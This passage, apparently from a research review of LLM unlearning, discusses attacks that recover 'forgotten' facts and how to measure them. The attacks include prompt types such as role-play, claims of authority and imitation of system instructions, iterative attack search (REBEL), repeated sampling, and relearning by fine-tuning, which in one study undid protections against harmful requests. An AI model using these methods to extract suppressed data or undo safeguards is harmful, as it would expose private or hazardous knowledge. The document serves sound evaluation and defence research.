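They then attacked the four methods that change the weights, using the 40 questions of the 1% task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote and revised eight kinds of prompts. A judge model fine-tuned on TOFU scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of replies that scored above 0.2.

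| Kind of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Claim of authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Imitation of system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct request | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical scenario | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Completing a text | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
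| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The rate without unlearning was 87.5%, so by this measure the four methods gave only 3 to 15 percentage points of protection. Microsoft Research's summary of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

The direct requests only asked the original question and for a full factual answer, yet they succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so the attackers' tricks alone don't explain this gap. Part of it probably comes from the scoring. Forget Quality compares a model's probabilities with those of a retain-only model, while the attack success rate compares its text with the true answer. If a retain-only model often writes something close to the true answer, an unlearned model can match it well and still appear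 to leak. Gupta and colleagues don't give an attack success rate for plain English questions, which would help separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring.

### What the judge counted as a leak

One member of the team read ten of the replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In two of the three disagreements, the judge counted a wrong reply as a leak. It gave 0.739 to the SimNPO model's wrong answer about Al-Kuwaiti's parents, more than the 0.646 it gave a correct reply from the AltPO model about a literary prize. The other wrong reply, which put an author in the genre of computer programming, scored 0.213, just above the threshold. In the third disagreement, the model revealed the fact but its reply scored 0.190, which counted as no leak.

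Ten replies are too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong. The researchers chose them to cover all the methods and kinds of prompt, not at random. Even if the sample had been random, seven agreements out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L over all 1,280 replies. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable on TOFU, because wrong answers there can also get high ROUGE scores, and a judge that scored replies on similar wording would also correlate well with ROUGE-L.

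Some of the leaks are surely real. Under attack, the NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence from the reference answer about how an author's parents had influenced his imagery and social commentary. The AltPO model did the same with a list of an author's themes. A model that had never seen these sentences would be very unlikely to write them, so they are the study's best evidence that facts survived unlearning. Other correct replies are much weaker evidence because they are easy to guess. The judge gave 0.953 to a reply that Al-Kuwaiti is male, and the study's main example of a recovered fact is his birthplace, Kuwait City.

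### The missing baseline

Gupta and colleagues report no attack on a retain-only model, so nobody knows how often a model that had never learned about the two authors would have passed the 0.2 threshold. The attack success rate of 74.7% therefore doesn't show that the attackers recovered 74.7% of the forgotten facts.

Suppose that a is the attack success rate after unlearning, b the rate before it, and g the rate for a retain-only model. A rough estimate of the share of taught knowledge that survived is

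(a − g) / (b − g).

For SimNPO, a is 74.7 and b is presumably 87.5. About 80% of the knowledge would have survived if g were 25, and about 27% if g were 70.

The value of b is also uncertain. The 87.5% figure is for what the researchers call "the unprotected base model", and they don't say whether this model had been trained on the TOFU authors. If it was the original Llama, which had not been trained on them, the 87.5% would consist almost entirely of wrong answers and lucky guesses.

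Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, tested a retain-only model on TOFU, using Llama-3.1-8B and ordinary questions instead of attacks. Direct questions named the author, while indirect ones gave only a general description, such as a Taiwanese author known for books on leadership. GPT-4o judged the replies and was told not to count information that a model could plausibly guess.

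| Model | Leaks on direct questions | Leaks on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Retain-only | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| Gradient difference | 0.00% | 2.05% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

The retain-only model seemed to leak forgotten facts on almost a quarter of the direct questions, although it had never seen those facts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to regularities that the retained and forgotten authors share. A similar baseline probably applies to the attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and it could be higher there because the threshold of 0.2 counted some wrong answers as leaks.

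On direct questions, the model treated with RMU leaked less than the retain-only model, which had never learned the facts. On indirect questions, the formula gives (14.55 − 3.60) / (15.60 − 3.60), so about 91% of the recoverable knowledge survived. NPO and gradient difference reached the level of the retain-only model on both kinds of question, but word overlap with the correct answers on the retain set fell from 0.995 to 0.486 with NPO and to 0.540 with gradient difference. With RMU, it fell only to 0.991.

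Kim and colleagues propose checking the model's replies instead of changing its weights. Their system, CURE, looks up the forgotten facts most relevant to a draft reply and rewrites the draft if it reveals one of them. It cut leaks to 2.25% on direct questions and 4.80% on indirect ones without changing the retain-set score. Like SPUL and ICUL, CURE only suppresses the facts. Still, it seems a better choice than NPO for a company that only lets people ask the model questions.

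### Questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages without adding adversarial wording. One Japanese translation failed a quality check, which left 279 questions for each of the four models. Only 33 of the 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German for every method, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

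This apparent forgetting may reflect the scoring, which was different here. A reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was above 0.3. A correct answer in Arabic shares almost no words with an English reference answer, so the score would miss it unless someone had translated one of them. There are also no rates from before unlearning to compare with. The models had learned about the authors in English, and a 3-billion-parameter model might have failed most of these questions in Hindi even then.

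### Asking again and again

Most tests record only the reply that a model produces when the program always picks the most probable next token. In ordinary use the choice is partly random, so the same question can bring different replies. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the worst of k such replies. If a single reply reveals the fact with probability p, the chance that at least one of k replies reveals it is

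1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing the fact, a user who asks 64 times has a 47% chance of seeing it. A fact also tends to appear in full, because once the model samples the first revealing token, the rest of the answer becomes very likely.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose steeply with k, the number of replies sampled, for nearly all existing methods, including on a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on TOFU. But sampling more replies also makes a lucky guess more likely. One of their questions, drawn from a set of news articles, was which number would replace bus route 666. The model retrained without the article also gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 replies.

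Their remedy is to ask the model the forget questions repeatedly during unlearning and add the most revealing replies to the forget set. On TOFU, this brought leakage close to zero even over 128 replies. A retain-only model would presumably guess correctly now and then in 128 attempts, so the unlearned model is safer than one that never learned the facts, but also recognisably different from it.

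*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the attack that Gupta and colleagues adapted. An attacking model writes prompts, a judge scores the replies, and the attacking model builds on the most successful prompts, trying up to 4,220 per question. The judge was much stricter in *REBEL*, and counted ambiguous replies with scores of around 0.8 as no leak. The table gives the percentage of 400 TOFU questions for which a 1-billion-parameter Llama leaked the answer.

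| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 random replies, without refining the prompt | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

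These results are more convincing than a 75% attack success rate with a lenient judge, because the same strict judge found almost no leaks on plain questions. For SimNPO, repetition alone accounts for most of the increase.

The main weakness is that the attacking model had the hidden answer when it wrote the prompts, so it could have included hints that a real attacker couldn't. The test is therefore better evidence that a revealing prompt exists than that someone who didn't know the fact could find one. The main results again include no retain-only model. The low figure for gradient difference may partly reflect damage to the model, since the method also erased much of the retain set in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

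Rybak and colleagues also ran the search on 100 WMDP biology questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where success rates ranged from 31% to 93%. These figures are harder to interpret because each question has only four options, and a search given the right letter might simply find wording that pushes the model towards it. NPO leaked more than SimNPO on these questions (60% to 33%) but less on TOFU, although the two methods had similar scores on plain questions in both tests.

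Milder rewording may not change how unlearning methods rank. *BLADE (2026)* tested unlearned TOFU models with paraphrased and altered questions, and its ranking of the methods was consistent with the standard scores. But its combined robustness score includes Model Utility, which makes some agreement likely.

### Methods that hold up, and why

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) reworded questions without hinting at the answers. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama families, using multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP. They turned the questions into conversations or poems, translated them, removed the technical terms, or put filler text in front.

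The method that failed most clearly was ELM (erasure of language memory). It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to around 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding filler text in another language raised accuracy to 57.3%, restoring 78% of the original model's margin over guessing. Unrelated filler contains no information about which letter is right, so the ELM model must have kept much of the knowledge. This is stronger evidence than a search that starts from the answer would provide.

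No other method failed in this way, but Jang and colleagues warn against taking that as proof of removal. Gradient difference and three methods designed to withstand tampering also lowered scores on a short version of MMLU, so some of their apparent robustness may come from the model becoming worse at understanding questions, including reworded ones. RMU and two other methods resisted the reworded questions while keeping general scores close to the original model's.

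The researchers doubt that RMU scored low because the answer format hid much of its knowledge. Only 40% of its replies were a single letter, as the test required, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers scored the rest as guesses, giving each a 25% chance of being correct, for a total of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. They got similar results when they used the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

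RMU therefore worked well on a whole subject but poorly on single facts. It leaked the most in the attacks by Gupta and colleagues and failed on indirect questions about authors in TOFU. RMU probably trains a model to react to conspicuous features of the text. A question about biology is full of technical terms, whereas a question about one author may have only the name, which the questioner can leave out. SUITE's tests also suggest this, since RMU's effect in them depended on the word "Challenger". Rybak and colleagues' low scores for RMU on TOFU are consistent with this explanation because their search built its prompts around the original question.

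### Working out a forgotten fact from others

A model may be able to infer a fact that it no longer recalls. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. To prevent this inference, the developer also has to remove at least one of the supporting facts.

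They tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, which are several times larger than the small models considered here. For each model, they chose the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths, which are chains of known facts that together imply the target. They measured a path's strength by the model's confidence in the fact on it that the model was least sure of. Their main score is 0 if unlearning leaves the paths as strong as before and 1 if it breaks them all.

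They compared forgetting only the targets, forgetting all the supporting facts they could find as well, and forgetting a selection of supporting facts that breaks every path found. To make the selection, they used a minimum cut, which finds the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that interrupts all the paths. If the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 60% confident that he is Ginny's, the second fact goes. These are the results for NPO with a retain term:

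| Model | Forget set | Paths broken | Answers to nearby questions unchanged | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 |

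Blocking inference can thus remove most of a model's knowledge surrounding the targets, with little effect on MMLU results. The minimum cut recovers much of the lost knowledge, but on Gemma it leaves many paths usable. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen with low-rank adapters, forgetting only the targets broke almost no paths. For three of the five methods the score was even negative, meaning the model had become more confident in the supporting facts.

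The score measures confidence in the supporting facts, but nobody checked whether the models combined them to answer a question about the target. A small model may often fail to do so even when it knows each fact. A model that had never read that Ron and Ginny are siblings could also infer it from knowing who their father is, so by the standard of the retain-only model, the inference isn't a failure of unlearning. Whether it matters depends on the purpose of unlearning, since a person who wants a medical condition forgotten gains little if the model can still deduce it from a list of prescriptions.

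### Do well-connected facts leak more?

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether a fact's links to other knowledge predict if it will leak. They used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two subjects, Harry Potter and the United States senators of 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a network linking names that appear together in the source texts. Each name in a question adds to the question's entanglement score. A central figure adds 1, a name one link away adds 0.85, a name two links away adds 0.85², and so on.

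Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often when the question had a high score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Training the models to give generic continuations in place of the specific ones weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set reversed it, to between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent damages well-connected facts repeatedly because they share many weights with the rest of the forget set.

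The reversal is consistent, but it predicts recall of any particular fact only weakly, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The researchers predicted recall better with a statistical model that combines several features of the network. Before any unlearning had taken place, the statistical model at its best assigned a higher risk to a question that would leak than to one that wouldn't in about 83% of pairs. A developer could use these predictions to decide which facts to test most thoroughly.

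To test whether the connections cause the leaks, the researchers rewrote questions to name more or fewer of the people and things involved. After the first method, naming more of them raised recall from 11% to 69%. After gradient ascent, naming more lowered recall from 13% to 4%, and naming fewer raised it from 37% to 62%. Extra names are also extra clues, which could explain the first result regardless of how the model stores facts. Extra clues can't explain why adding names lowered recall after gradient ascent, so that result is better evidence for the researchers' account. But the recall figures from before the rewriting fit that account badly. The gradient-ascent models recalled 37% of the facts behind highly connected questions and 13% of those behind loosely connected ones, whereas a negative correlation would mean lower recall for the highly connected questions.

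## Whether forgotten facts come back after further training or compression

Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further or compress it to run on a smaller device. People do both for ordinary reasons, and either can bring back facts the model had stopped giving in its answers.

### What a relearning test measures

A relearning test, in which an unlearned model gets a little more training, is hard to interpret if the training text contains the forgotten facts, because that text would teach them to any model. Suppose the share of forget questions answered correctly rises from 5% to 60%. If a retain-only model reaches 55% after the same training, nearly all of the rise is new learning. If the retain-only model reaches only 20%, the unlearned model gained much more from the same training, presumably because some of the old knowledge survived.

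*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between lists of numbers. It builds on work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that further training image models on only the retained images restored accuracy on the forgotten images for most unlearning methods, but not for a model retrained without the forgotten images. They define a method as resistant to tampering if the unlearned model, after further training, does no better on the forgotten data than the retrained model does after the same training.

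Comparing the two models only before further training can be misleading. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who took a model with a certain capability and trained it to behave like one that had never had it. With further training, it still regained the capability faster than the other model learned it. TOFU's Forget Quality compares models only before further training, so a perfect score doesn't rule out this head start.

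For facts from pretraining there is usually no retain-only model, so researchers need another control. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced one in 2024, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and tried to make a model forget all of them. They then trained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess the date of an unrelated earthquake, so if the model gets the held-out dates right more often than chance, it must have kept them.

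With this design, Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scored 60% on four-option questions before unlearning would return to about 53%, which restores 79% of its margin over guessing, still most of what it knew.

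The extra training may only get the model to answer questions normally again. A model that answers normally but lacks the facts can still only guess, so the test remains sound, but a hidden connection between the training facts and the test facts would weaken it. TOFU's fictitious authors are a poor choice for this reason, since an author's surname can reveal their birthplace.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Zhili Feng and colleagues, argues that some tests add substantial new information to the model and so reteach it what it had forgotten. The paper recommends keeping such information to a minimum. Deeb and Roger's design does this by leaving the tested facts out of the training text. With a retain-only control, the training may still teach facts, but it teaches them to both the unlearned model and the control. The objection applies fully to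 a test that trains on the forget set without a control.

The objection does not explain every recovery. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) applied three recovery methods to models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and two other unlearning methods, and reports that forgotten knowledge came back without any added knowledge. For most of the models, recovery was higher on questions that require combining several facts than on questions about a single fact.

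Relearning tests require a new training run for every model, so a forecast that takes less compute would be useful. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes J-Access, a measure of how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is before any further training. Models with higher J-Access tended to recover more, but the rank correlation was only 0.35. They also tended to need fewer training steps to recover the knowledge, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.70. J-Access could help a developer choose which models to test first, but it is too weak a predictor to replace the test.

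### When the new training is harmless

Forgotten material can also return after training on text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, describe two earlier cases. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters, and it recited the passage again. Deeb and Roger found that training on subjects such as chemistry could restore a model's ability to answer business questions it had unlearned.

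The usual explanation for why further training brings back forgotten facts was that the new text shared their topic. The BLUR benchmark sorted training texts by how close they were to the forgotten material, and training on the closest texts restored the most of it. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets differed in size, so the larger ones also produced more updates, because BLUR made one pass through each set. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the highest recovery along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

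They propose that sentence form matters more than topic, and tested this on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, which had to forget ten authors. Each test question gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name, and an answer counted only if it contained that exact name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions worded almost identically to the test questions, but asking for the full names of different authors.

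Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The set about other authors' names scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the set about the same authors scored 0.23.

Under all three unlearning methods tested, training on other authors' names brought back more of the forgotten names than training on the same authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors recovered nothing, while training on other authors' names recovered forgotten names within a few updates. This difference is more striking because the set about the same authors contains their names. Its example answer states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which nearly gives away the answer to the test question. A model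 could not work out "Basil Mahfouz" from the set about other authors, so this recovery is good evidence that the name had survived unlearning.

The results on BLUR's own texts are better evidence against the importance of topic than for the importance of sentence form. All of the relearning sets there scored between 0.18 and 0.23 for similarity, too narrow a range to show whether form makes a difference.

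An answer to a name question consists mostly of stock phrasing ("The full name of the fictitious author born in...") followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on each part separately and found that it rose much more on the phrasing than on the name during unlearning, so the model had mainly forgotten the phrasing. Further training on questions about other authors restores the phrasing, and the model then produces the name again.

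Their remedy is to have GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. With no fixed phrasing to suppress, training has to act on the names. After 50 unlearning steps on the reworded questions, none of the names came back during relearning. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which reduced the damage to other knowledge:

| Average of three utility scores | Original forget questions | Reworded forget questions |
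|---|---|---|
| Retained authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Using reworded questions raised word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors from 0.10 to 0.41, but the model was still badly damaged, since Maini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-7B had started at 0.98. The remedy improves the trade-off between forgetting and competence, but the trade-off remains poor. The improvement is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that facts a model had learned in several wordings were also easier to forget selectively.

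Yoon and colleagues point out that a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can reject training data about a person whose details the model has forgotten, but can hardly reject every dataset that uses similar sentences. Training through low-rank adapters restored the names faster than training all the weights did. Models that had only learned to refuse were far more vulnerable than those treated with unlearning methods.

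### A theory of why harmless training works

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account that could explain benign relearning. Let S be the probability that the model gives an answer that doesn't reveal the forgotten fact. For an answer one token long, the model's probabilities are then

p = S × p₀ + (1 − S) × p₁,

where p₀ describes how it chooses among answers that don't reveal the fact, and p₁ how it chooses among those that do. Unlearning can raise S from 0.1 to 0.99 and leave p₁ as it was. The revealing answers have become rare, but their relative probabilities are the same as before. If later training lowers S, they return intact.

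A small training step changes S by an amount proportional to

S(1 − S) × (p₀ − p₁) · K(t − p),

where t stands for the token that the new training text contains and K for how strongly training on one piece of text affects the model's predictions on another. Harmless text can therefore lower S if it is linked closely enough, through K, to the revealing answers. The factor S(1 − S) is about 0.01 when S is 0.99 and 0.25 when S is 0.5, so the formula also implies that recovery should start slowly and then speed up.

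The account doesn't depend on whether the link comes from topic or from sentence form. Yoon and colleagues found that updates from the questions about other authors' names pointed in much the same direction as updates from the forgotten questions, which fits a large K.

Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B towards a behaviour, such as giving safe answers, and then trained it back until it behaved as it had at the start. The first round still had an effect. On the safety data, the typical probability of a token from the first training set was 0.25 in the original model and 0.35 after the longest first round and its reversal. Models with a longer first round also regained the behaviour faster.

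These experiments concern safety, tone and misaligned behaviour, so they support the general mechanism without testing it on forgotten facts. Huang and colleagues describe their account of benign relearning as a candidate explanation. It covers facts taught by fine-tuning and methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, which change the probabilities of answers, but it doesn't cover facts learned in pretraining or the RMU method, which acts on the model's activations.

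### Forgetting almost everything

A model that has forgotten much more might be harder to restore. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tried an extreme form of forgetting, in which the developer lists only what the model should keep, such as medicine or mathematics, and the model forgets the rest. The model generates varied text, and training makes it as uncertain as possible about that text, while ordinary training preserves the chosen subject. When a question leaves the model almost completely uncertain, the program returns a fixed refusal.

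Versions that kept medicine resisted attack very well. Before training, prompts designed to get around safety rules succeeded between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Afterwards they succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. The cost fell almost entirely on other subjects, as these accuracy figures in percent show:

| Model | Medical questions, before and after | MMLU, before and after | School mathematics, before and after |
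|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.7 → 36.1 | 31.3 → 24.9 | 13.1 → 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9 → 44.7 | 39.3 → 29.8 | 18.5 → 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.9 → 35.4 | 34.5 → 24.0 | 42.7 → 1.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50.6 → 47.5 | 44.2 → 23.1 | 71.3 → 0.4 |

Sasaki and colleagues then trained such a model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The success rate of attacks rose to about 40%, compared with 39% to 60% for models fine-tuned on the medical data without any unlearning. The 400 examples therefore seem to have undone most of the protection. The model must have kept the ability to answer harmful requests, because so few ordinary examples could hardly have taught it.

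The test measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, not whether any particular fact came back. It does show that a model can drop to guessing level on a general exam and still keep much of what it was supposed to lose, so lost competence is poor evidence of removal. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, which rules out any model released for download.

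### BLADE, a strong method on clean tests

*BLADE* shows how much results on clean queries can differ from results after relearning. The method makes the model uncertain about each token of a forgotten answer, but only up to a set level, whereas gradient ascent continues without limit and ruins the model. Before each forgetting step, the model trains on the retain set for a few steps to repair any damage. If the loss on the retain set still exceeds a limit, a penalty rises quickly and falls slowly. All the training updates low-rank adapters.

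On TOFU, BLADE forgot the targets with hardly any loss of utility:

| Model and task | Model Utility: retain-only, BLADE | Probability of forgotten answers: retain-only, BLADE | Word overlap with forgotten answers: retain-only, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1% | 0.597, 0.599 | 0.166, 0.002 | 0.414, 0.038 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 10% | 0.591, 0.593 | 0.116, 0.009 | 0.379, 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 0.663, 0.654 | 0.179, 0.000 | 0.409, 0.015 |
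| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 0.661, 0.647 | 0.115, 0.005 | 0.382, 0.038 |

BLADE's composite score is higher when utility is high and the values in the other two columns are low, so an unlearned model can score above one that never learned the facts. On the 1% task with the 1-billion-parameter model, BLADE scored 0.81 and the retain-only model 0.66. BLADE's higher score doesn't show more complete forgetting, because the method pushed the correct answers far below the probability that an uninformed model would give them. The unlearned model also sometimes produced meaningless characters when asked about a forgotten author.

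After one pass of training on the forget set, BLADE's composite score fell by 69% on average over both models and all three task sizes. The score of its closest rival, PDU, fell by 61%. BLADE's average had been about 0.82, so it ended near 0.25. SimNPO scored about the same on the smaller model without any relearning, in a configuration where the model had barely forgotten anything.

The test can't show how much of the fall is recovery, even though the fall looks like complete failure. The experiment trained the model on the forget set itself and did not include a retain-only model given the same pass for comparison. Some of the fall would have occurred even in a model that had never seen the authors. The experiment also used only one random seed. It shows that an attacker who already has the forgotten data can put it back into the model, but this would be true even after perfect removal.

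If the developer distributes BLADE's adapters as a separate file, an attacker may not need any training to recover the forgotten facts, because switching the adapters off restores the original model. A developer who releases the weights would have to merge the adapters into them first.

### Rehearsing the attack during unlearning

Another approach prepares the model to resist relearning while it unlearns. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tested many unlearning techniques on models of 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Almost all the techniques raised the loss on the forget set, but further training usually brought it straight back down.

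MUDMAN uses meta-learning to simulate the attack during training. It trains a copy of the model on the forget set, calculates the change that would make the copy forget, and applies that change to the main model. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning only switches off the parts of the network that hold a skill, and that further unlearning then can't target those parts. Training the copy switches them back on, so the method can keep weakening them.

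The largest improvement came from a rule for protecting other abilities. MUDMAN changes a weight only if the direction that would help forgetting would also help performance on the retain set. Most methods allow damage to other abilities and try to repair it with retain training. A third component keeps the size of the forgetting updates constant, because they otherwise shrink late in the process.

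The researchers tried to make the models forget how to write Python and, separately, biology texts related to hazardous knowledge. In the biology experiment, they rejected any run that lowered accuracy on MMLU, excluding its biology and health questions, by more than one percentage point. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also uses meta-learning, though they used a simplified version of TAR without its first stage.

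Sondej and colleagues' baseline was a model that skipped unlearning but received the same later training, and it scored 43.5% on the biology part of WMDP. That score shows what an attacker would have without any protection, but not what a model would score if it had learned the material only during relearning, so the test can't separate surviving knowledge from new knowledge. They also tuned each method over hundreds of trials to best withstand one fixed relearning procedure, and a different procedure might recover more. They say that Deeb and Roger's held-out facts would be needed to settle whether the capability is gone.

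### Minor Component Unlearning

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B forget a set of facts, then trained it on 80% of them and tested it on the held-out 20%.

They first looked at why relearning is so easy. A model's activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few dominant directions, and gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change in the minor directions.

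In a simplified version of the training, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share of a change that relearning has reversed after t steps is about

1 − e^(−cvt),

where v is the amount of variation in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variation of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% in the second. The dominant directions carry what many examples have in common, so training on some of the facts restores them for the others too.

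Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) leaves the dominant directions out of the forget loss, so the unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of the network's feed-forward layers away from its original direction. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 25% on the WMDP questions.

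| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: after unlearning | Cyber: after relearning | Biology: MMLU | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
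| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

RMU looked successful after unlearning, but relearning restored 91% of the original model's margin over guessing on the cyber questions. With the best combination, relearning restored 20% of that margin on cyber and about 4% on biology. That combination also kept almost all of the MMLU score, while plain RMU lost 12 to 20 points. Resistance to relearning therefore doesn't have to come at the expense of general competence. Both seem to improve when a method avoids changing what many texts share.

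CIR accounts for most of the gain. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered the score after relearning by 18.6 points on cyber and 29.1 on biology, and then adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6 and 3.3 points. Without CIR, MCU made little difference.

Xiao and colleagues also report that adding MCU reduced the rise in accuracy during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7 on the cyber questions. Half of that reduction comes from a higher score before relearning (25.9% instead of 20.2%), so the score after relearning is the better measure.

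When they removed the same number of middling or random directions instead of the dominant ones, the score after relearning on cyber was about 37%, no better than without MCU, which supports their explanation. A version that didn't treat the average activation as a separate direction scored 35.4% on biology after relearning, worse than leaving MCU out. On a third set of facts, the years of twentieth-century events, the best combination ended at 30.9%, compared with 64.3% for RMU. MCU also reduced how much scores rose during relearning on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

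These are the strongest results here for resistance to relearning, because the design keeps the tested facts out of the training text and the models remain useful. A longer attack, or one that uses different text, might still recover more. Xiao and colleagues argue mathematically that even unlimited training would not reliably restore the minor directions, but their argument relies on the same simplified picture of training.

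### Compression to fewer bits

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many phones. People often run small models in this form, so test results from the full-precision weights may not apply to the model they use.

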